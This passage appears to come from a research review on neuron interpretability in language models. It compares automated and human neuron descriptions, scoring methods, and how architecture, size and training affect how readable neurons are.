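Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, still used written descriptions but generated many for each neuron and selected the best. For one neuron in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, four of the five descriptions mentioned things like technical terms and capital letters, and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. With only one description, this neuron would probably have looked unreadable.

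To make this affordable, they trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, to predict activations directly from a description. They also trained the explainer, a version of GPT-4o mini, on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. Describing the whole model then cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. More attempts kept raising the average score, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

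The comparison with people covered 100 random neurons. Four people wrote trial descriptions, and the highest scorer, one of the researchers, described all 100. This person saw the same kind of examples as the explainer and could revise each description after seeing its score. The explainer's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and the person's scored 0.55.

The trained simulator had learned from similar automatic descriptions, so it might have favoured them. With an ordinary prompted model as the simulator, the explainer still averaged slightly higher than the person, 0.38 to 0.34, but it had 25 attempts per neuron, compared with about three for the person.

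Changing the simulator therefore mattered much more than changing the writer. The person and the explainer also tended to do well or badly on the same neurons, which is the best evidence here that people and language models agree about which neurons are readable. But the experiment tested only how well each described a neuron. The person didn't choose the neurons, write counterexamples or ablate anything, and these are the parts of a manual search most likely to give different results from an automated search.

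### Several descriptions for one neuron

*NeuronScope* allows a neuron to have more than one description. GPT-4o first lists everything that might activate the neuron, then splits the list into separate conditions. The method groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o rewrites each group's description up to five times to improve its score. The table shows results averaged over four layers of each model.

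| Model | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting | Meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.53 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 4.9 |

Rewriting clearly improves the results, but both columns use the same separated meanings, so the improvement doesn't show that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one. The study also has no comparison with human descriptions.

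The count of meanings is also hard to interpret. For the neuron that responds to university towns, the method produced three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town in the world, which includes the first two. A method based on Choi and colleagues' work produced a single description, certain American cities in connection with institutions there, which is closer to what a person would notice. This example suggests that some of the 4.9 meanings per neuron in Llama are overlapping versions of one concept.

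### Cheaper scores and a wider range of activations

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had a language model score descriptions by answering yes-or-no questions instead of predicting an activation for every token. In detection, the model reads a description and decides which passages should activate the unit. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. A description such as "verbs" might do well on fuzzing, because verbs are easy to spot, but badly on detection, because almost every passage contains one.

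With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 units costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. The lower cost makes it practical to test each unit on far more passages, including ones that activate it weakly or not at all. Fuzzing scores also correlated best with people's ratings of descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

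Most of this work concerned SAE features. EleutherAI found that one person's descriptions of 35 GPT-2 features were similar to those from language models. Paulo and colleagues later extended the comparison to 100 features. The table shows their results alongside those for neurons. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations for the SAE features.

| Study | Units | Score | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
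| Choi and colleagues | 100 neurons | Trained simulator | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Choi and colleagues | 100 neurons | Prompted simulator | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 SAE features | Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 SAE features | Detection | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 SAE features | Simulation | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The person's descriptions score higher than the language model's on simulation in one study and lower in the other, while the two score about the same on fuzzing and detection. In the 2023 OpenAI study, people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. The later results suggest that language models have roughly caught up, at least when descriptions are judged by score.

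Paulo and colleagues also scored the models' own neurons, after keeping only the 32 most active on each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median score was 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.53 on detection, barely above the 0.51 for random descriptions. Choi and colleagues had found good descriptions for many neurons in the chat version of the same model. The two results are compatible because Choi and colleagues chose among many descriptions and tested them mostly on the strongest activations, while Paulo and colleagues tested theirs across the whole range.

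The choice of examples also affects what the explainer writes. For one SAE feature, the top examples led to a description of buffers as barriers. With examples from the whole range, the description also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, a wide sample led to a vague description about prepositions, which scored 0.57, while the top examples showed that the feature responded to food and raised the score to 0.89. On average, descriptions based on the wider sample scored slightly higher.

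### An audit of GPT-4's best descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows that a neuron description with a high simulation score can still have serious flaws. Its sample was 300 neurons drawn at random from the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, which were about 0.6 per cent of the total by the paper's count.

Their observational test checked each description for two kinds of error. First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. Then they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them. The test treats the description as a predictor of the neuron's firing, so precision is the share of fitting phrases on which the neuron fired, and recall is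 the share of the neuron's firings that the description covered.

Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. In the test sentences, a neuron with the description "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one for colours fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". The descriptions were still informative, since descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written the descriptions from each neuron's strongest activations.

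The researchers use a simple example to explain how such descriptions could score above 0.8. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description says "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five top-activating passages and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so they can't expose the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

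$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

The mistake would therefore go unnoticed 99.5 per cent of the time. A person checking the neuron by hand would probably try "2001" straight away.

The intervention test checks whether a neuron carries the concept named in its description. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers run the first prompt but give the neuron the activation it had on the second. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They used tasks like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, and swapped the activations of both single neurons and whole groups.

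Groups of neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions and scores had about as much effect as random groups, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. A simpler search, which chose neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept's own words, found groups with a much larger effect. In this case, two automated searches of the same model clearly found different neurons.

The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Arora and colleagues later changed answers by steering one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering can push an activation well outside its normal range.

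### How later methods address the audit

Detection partly meets the observational test because it includes passages that don't activate the unit. But random passages rarely contain near misses, and testing the description "the years 2000 and 2001" requires passages that contain "2001". Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate similar features as counterexamples. EleutherAI had a language model write new passages from a description, much like the first half of the observational test, but many descriptions led to passages that didn't activate their features. Foote and colleagues tested substitute words while building neuron graphs but evaluated the finished graphs only on top-activating examples. Choi and colleagues and *NeuronScope* don't deliberately include near misses in their scoring.

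For the causal question, Paulo and colleagues proposed an intervention score. They change a feature's activation while the model writes, then ask whether a second model finds the description more likely after reading the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

Here $z$ is the description and $p$ is the probability the second model assigns to it. If the probability of "reputation" rises from 0.02 to 0.2, the score for that pair of texts is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.

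This can reveal units whose role is unclear from the text that activates them. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia that fires on a mix of function words and punctuation but makes "she" and "her" more likely to come next. In Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a search based only on activations would miss some units with a clear role. These results are for SAE features, so they don't overturn the audit's findings about neurons.

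### How much the strongest activations leave out

Both people and language models usually start from the examples that activate a neuron most, so they may make the same mistakes. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured how much of a neuron's effect those examples account for in ResNet-50, a vision model. The researchers set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how the model's accuracy and error changed on every image. They then added up the changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

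| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The 0.2 per cent of images that a neuron responds to most strongly matter more than seven times as much as the average image, but are so few that they account for only 1.5 per cent of the effect. A neuron can also respond to different things at different strengths. One responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to animals that look like dogs, so someone who looked only at its top images would call it a snow neuron.

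These figures are for a vision model, and a language-model neuron's effect could be more concentrated if the neuron is usually inactive. Choi and colleagues noticed the same kind of problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where some neurons important for a behaviour had activations below the range their descriptions covered. They didn't measure how much of each neuron's effect came from those activations.

Human judgement is an imperfect standard for checking the rest of the range. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that earlier studies of vision neurons usually asked people only whether a description matched the top images. A fuller test requires raters to label images from the whole dataset, but paid online raters made mistakes about 13 per cent of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If 10 images in 1,000 showed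 a lizard, a typical rater would correctly label about nine of them but wrongly label about 129 of the other 990 as lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this problem by combining several ratings per image and choosing the most informative images to label.

### Using the same search for every model size

Using different search methods on different models can easily create an apparent difference between model sizes. Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, for the same neurons and descriptions. That gap of 0.23 is larger than the average score in GPT-2 XL, which was 0.15. If a small model were scored with the first simulator and a large model with the second, readability would seem to fall sharply with size.

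*NeuronScope* used one procedure for all three of its models, and its scores fall steadily as model size increases from 2 to 8 billion parameters. But the models come from different families, and the study covered only the 200 neurons that fired most often in each layer. That is 2.2 per cent of each layer in Gemma 2 2B and 1.4 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, so the selection was stricter in the larger model. Neurons that fire very often may also be unusually broad or mixed.

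A fair test would draw a random sample of neurons from each model, at the same relative depths, and use the same explainer, number of attempts and scoring method. The simulator shouldn't have been trained on neurons from only one of the models. For every neuron, the test should use the same body of text and the same rule to choose the top passages, passages from the rest of the activation range, and some near misses.

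Whether two models have been searched with equal effort depends on what is being measured. A person could estimate the share of concept neurons by spending the same time on each of 500 random neurons per model, even though 500 is 4 per cent of the neurons in Pythia-70M and 0.1 per cent of those in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Finding the best French neuron requires searching every neuron in both models, because a sample of 500 would be much less likely to include it in the larger one.

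People should also describe some of the same neurons without knowing which model they come from. Existing comparisons don't include human descriptions for models of several sizes, so they can't show whether the explainer does worse relative to people as models grow. If it does, part of the fall in automated scores comes from the explainer. A weak explainer is a much less likely cause if scores for human descriptions fall just as fast.

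## Can size be separated from architecture and training data?

Even if researchers searched every model in the same way, a difference between a small and a large model could come from something other than size. Pythia-6.9B is both deeper and wider than Pythia-70M, with 32 layers of 16,384 neurons instead of 6 layers of 2,048. Each of its neurons also takes input from a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates instead of 512. These changes could have opposite effects. In vision models, Zimmermann and colleagues found signs that wider layers help but extra layers don't.

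Models from different families also differ in their nonlinearities, tokenizers and training text. A word that is a single token in one model may be several tokens in another, so a neuron there would have to detect a combination of tokens. A model trained on little French is less likely to develop a neuron for French.

Models of different sizes trained on the same text get different amounts of data per parameter, so their training isn't equivalent. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 per parameter for the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues probed and 43 for the largest. The number of shared neurons barely changes late in training, but the best French neuron might still be improving in the largest model.

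The table lists the main size comparisons, including one from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), in which people rated neurons in models with 1 to 64 layers.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed with size |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues, Pythia 70M–6.9B | Training text and order, tokenizer, concepts | Width, depth, share of neurons passing the filter |
| Fedzechkina and colleagues, Pythia 70M–12B | Training text and order, tokenizer, concepts | Width, depth |
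| Wang and colleagues, Pythia 70M–6.9B | Training text and order, tokenizer, number of neurons sampled | Width, depth, share of neurons sampled |
| Dravid and colleagues, Pythia 14M–410M | Training text, tokenizer, matching rule | Width; depth only above 70M |
| Dravid and colleagues, four families | Test text, matching rule | Width, depth, training text, tokenizer, design |
| Voita and colleagues, OPT 125M–66B | Nonlinearity, test text | Width, depth, placement of rescaling in one model |
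| Suau and colleagues, within each family | Concepts, threshold | Width, depth |
| Bills and colleagues, explanation scores | Explainer, simulator | Width, depth |
| *NeuronScope*, 2–8 billion parameters | Description and scoring method | Width, depth, training text, tokenizer, design |
| Elhage and colleagues, 1–64 layers | Training text, rating rule | Width, depth |

Only one row lets us look at width alone, because the three smallest Pythia models all have six layers. The number of shared neurons grew faster across these models than from 70 to 410 million parameters, where width doubled and depth quadrupled. Extra layers may add fewer shared neurons than extra width does, but growth could also slow with size for some other reason.

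### Making neurons compete

Changing the nonlinearity at a fixed size gives the clearest evidence that architecture matters. GELU, a common choice, acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a softmax linear unit (SoLU), in which a neuron's output also depends on the other neurons in its layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \times \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, and the exponentials give most of that total to the largest inputs. In a layer of four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread evenly over all four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to 0.25 on each, whereas GELU would leave about 0.84. This difference should encourage features to line up with single neurons during training.

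SoLU alone made neurons much more readable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the performance loss was greater in larger models. Adding layer normalisation, a rescaling step, straight after SoLU restored almost all of the lost performance. The resulting models performed like ordinary models within about 5 per cent of their own size, from 10 million to 50 billion parameters.

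Some of the researchers then rated 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model each came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, typically reading 20 passages, and counted it as readable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent. With only 60 neurons per model, the standard error of that nine-point gap is also about nine points, so SoLU may have no real benefit at the largest size. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so normalisation probably accounts for some of the improvement.

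The share of readable neurons in this experiment's ordinary models stayed roughly constant from 1 layer to 64, while OpenAI's explanation scores fell as models grew. But a neuron for the word "apple" could be rated readable as easily as one for music, so a constant share could hide a shift from token-level neurons to concept neurons. The researchers had the impression that the largest model represented more sophisticated concepts, which a rater might not recognise in two minutes.

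Elhage and colleagues have since become more pessimistic about this test because it covers only strong activations. A design that encourages neurons to activate strongly for only one concept could leave their weaker activations spread across several.

There is some evidence that SoLU did this. Layer normalisation subtracts the layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the overall scale of the activations doesn't affect the output. SoLU turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but normalisation turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). A weak feature spread over two neurons therefore reaches the rest of the model at full strength. The raters saw activations from before normalisation, so they would have seen only about 0.37 on each neuron.

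To check for such hidden features, one researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After normalisation, many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal, and the researcher knew whether each passage came from before or after normalisation. But the result is consistent with performance recovering once normalisation let spread-out features through. SoLU seems to give some features their own neurons and hide others in activations too small for most searches to detect.

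Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2023 that training models with different activation functions, including a sparse one, raised explanation scores. The results support the idea that readability depends on design as well as size, but they should be read with the same caution as the SoLU ratings, because explanation scores also depend heavily on the strongest activations.

Gated MLPs complicate comparisons between model families because Llama and Gemma use them, while GPT-2, OPT and Pythia don't. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL also differ in many other ways, so comparing their explanation scores doesn't isolate the effect of gating.

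### Splitting a layer into experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. A model can therefore grow in total size without using more parameters on each token. A model without experts is called dense.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used sparse probes to look for 58 concepts in 12 models. Neurons inside experts detected the concepts better than neurons in dense models, and the gap was largest when the probe could use only one neuron. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, clearly beat the dense OLMo-7B. The two have about the same total size, so total size can't explain the difference.

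Among the mixture-of-experts models, those that used a smaller fraction of their experts per token tended to do better. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent. Using a smaller fraction may explain the trend, but these models come from different developers and differ in many other ways.

The search also favoured the experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If 95 per cent of those tokens contain the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. Unless researchers rebalance the sample after routing, a high score may reflect which tokens the router sent more than the neuron's selectivity. They also reported the best of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, whereas OLMo-7B has only 32 MLPs to search. The two models' training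 text differs too.

*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports a similar single-neuron advantage in a study of personalised text. The study used the same token filter and chose the best expert by its accuracy on the test data, so these concerns remain.

Toy networks allow a fairer comparison. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, gave each network 100 features to store in 20 dimensions, either in one block (the dense network) or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension, which means less superposition, but the dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately. The layer that stores the features has no nonlinearity and therefore no privileged basis, so the result shows how crowded the features are but not whether they line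 up with neurons.

### Training with mostly zero weights

As an ordinary model gets wider, it gains both neurons and connections to each neuron. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

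This let them widen a model without adding connections. If a million nonzero weights are divided among 10,000 neurons, each neuron has 100 on average. With 40,000 neurons, the average is 25. Having fewer connections per neuron makes it harder for a neuron to combine many unrelated features and for the model to spread one feature over many neurons.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error below a target, then counted the remaining connections. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction error on the training text.

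In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detected an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Only some of the units in this circuit had the same meaning throughout the training text.

With the number of layers and nonzero weights held constant, wider models predicted text better and had smaller circuits. Allowing more nonzero weights in a model of the same total size also improved prediction, but made the circuits larger. Extra neurons and extra connections therefore had opposite effects on interpretability. Ordinary models gain both as they grow, so when they are compared, the effect of extra connections could hide the benefit of extra neurons.

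Small circuits don't necessarily contain more concept neurons. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several units that also had other functions. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and their method needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. The trend may not continue in models the size of Llama.

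In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of circuits. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those tokens. A good rule had to account for at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect and also hold on new samples.

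Two of the models shared an architecture and a training corpus of simple stories, but only one was sparse. On new text, 9.6 per cent of nonzero weights in the sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5 per cent in the dense one. On the text used to write the rules, the figures were 21.4 and 13.2 per cent, so most of the dense model's rules that seemed reliable at first failed on new text. Single weights in the dense model usually had much smaller effects, which makes any rule harder to confirm, so some of the gap may come from measurement. The result is also about weights, not neurons.

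### Suppressing selective units during training

If larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, as *Learning from Emergence* proposes, suppressing such neurons should help a model of fixed size. Wang and colleagues tried this in Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They added a penalty to the training objective for activations far from a unit's average:

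$$L_{\text{MS}} = \log\,(z-\bar z)^2$$

Here $z$ is the activation and $\bar z$ is its average. The penalty applied to the most extreme 2 per cent of units in two middle layers.

The penalty raised average accuracy over three benchmarks by 1.0 to 4.7 per cent relative to ordinary training. In the largest model, the average rose from 56.4 to 57.5 per cent when the questions came without worked examples. These gains are small, and the models trained for only a tenth of the usual number of steps. In one of the six comparisons, randomly switching off a fifth of the units helped just as much. On another benchmark, of easier science questions, the penalty reduced accuracy in five of six comparisons.

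The penalty also acted on the output of each transformer block, which is part of the residual stream. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when training suppresses concept neurons in an MLP.

The SoLU results are more direct evidence on whether readable neurons hurt performance, and they are mixed. Without normalisation, models with more readable neurons performed worse, which supports the idea that mixing features is useful. Adding normalisation restored performance, and many neurons stayed readable, at least at their strongest activations. A model can apparently have more readable neurons without losing ability, as long as it can still mix features somewhere.

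Wang and colleagues also write that monosemanticity has become harder to detect as models grow, and cite three earlier papers. One is the Pythia study by Gurnee and colleagues, in which detecting a concept took fewer neurons on average in larger models. Another, *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer, so it couldn't establish a trend with size.

Their own experiments support this claim only for randomly chosen neurons. When they used sparse probes to choose the ten best neurons at each size, the average F1 for natural languages stayed high from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For programming languages, only the smallest model did much worse. The best monosemantic neurons for these concepts were therefore no harder to find in larger models.

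The choice of labels also affected these results. Of 37 neurons with an F1 above 0.9 for a programming language, 21 detected Python and none detected HTML or XML. A trend across nine programming languages may therefore mostly reflect Python neurons.

### Models of the same size with different training

None of the comparisons in the table changes the training text while keeping size and architecture fixed. BERT large and RoBERTa large come close, because they have nearly the same architecture and RoBERTa was trained on about ten times as much text. In the study by Suau and colleagues, RoBERTa large had expert units for nearly twice as many concepts when the test was whether a word was present, but for slightly fewer when the test was which meaning a word had. The extra text may have produced better word detectors without producing more detectors for meaning, but RoBERTa also has a different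 tokenizer and training objective, which could explain the difference instead.

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are the same size but differ in how many universal neurons they have, and this comparison can't show whether training text or design is responsible. Chinese neurons in Llama, Qwen and SmolLM differ in how many other languages they respond to. These models differ in architecture and size as well as in how much Chinese they were trained on, so the effect of language mix can't be isolated.

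The effect of post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a chat assistant, should be easier to isolate. Developers often release versions of a model from before and after this stage, and both have the same size, architecture and original training text. Choi and colleagues studied the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and Paulo and colleagues studied the version before post-training, but their methods differed too much for a comparison to show the effect of post-training.

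### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could separate these causes by training models with every combination of two widths, two depths, two kinds of MLP and two corpora. Five seeds for each of the 16 combinations would give 80 models, all using the same tokenizer. Researchers could then use saved checkpoints to compare the models after the same number of tokens, and again after the same number of tokens per parameter.

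Changing one factor at a time from a single starting model would need fewer runs, but it could give the wrong answer. Suppose the two corpora contain different amounts of French, and the best French neurons have these invented F1 scores:

| Training text | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% French | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10% French | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A narrow model trained on the second corpus can have a good French neuron because that corpus contains enough French. Someone who used only the first corpus would wrongly conclude that a good French neuron needs a wide model. SoLU may be a real example of such an interaction, since its benefit was about 25 points in models with up to 40 layers but only nine at 64.

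Several seeds are necessary because a good neuron can appear in one training run but not in another. If F1 varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two averages of five seeds has a standard error of about 0.03. The experiment could then detect the gain of 0.20 in the table but not the gain of 0.02.

Researchers would use one search procedure for every model, with the same concepts and negative examples, taken from text outside both corpora. Any filter would keep the same share of neurons in each model. Researchers would record the best neuron for each concept and the share of concept neurons in a random sample. If the design included mixture-of-experts models, they would test those models' neurons on all tokens, counting a neuron as inactive whenever the router didn't select its expert. They would also need two dense models for comparison, one with the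 same total number of parameters and one with the same number in use per token.

Researchers could begin with three existing models. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers, but the larger model is twice as wide. Pythia-1B is as wide as Pythia-1.4B but has only 16 layers. Running the same search on all three would give a first estimate of the separate effects of width and depth, though it would rely on a single training seed for each of the two larger models.

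EleutherAI also trained a second version of each main Pythia model on the same text with duplicates removed. The two versions have the same size and architecture, so comparing them would test Olah's suggestion that memorised passages make neurons less clear.
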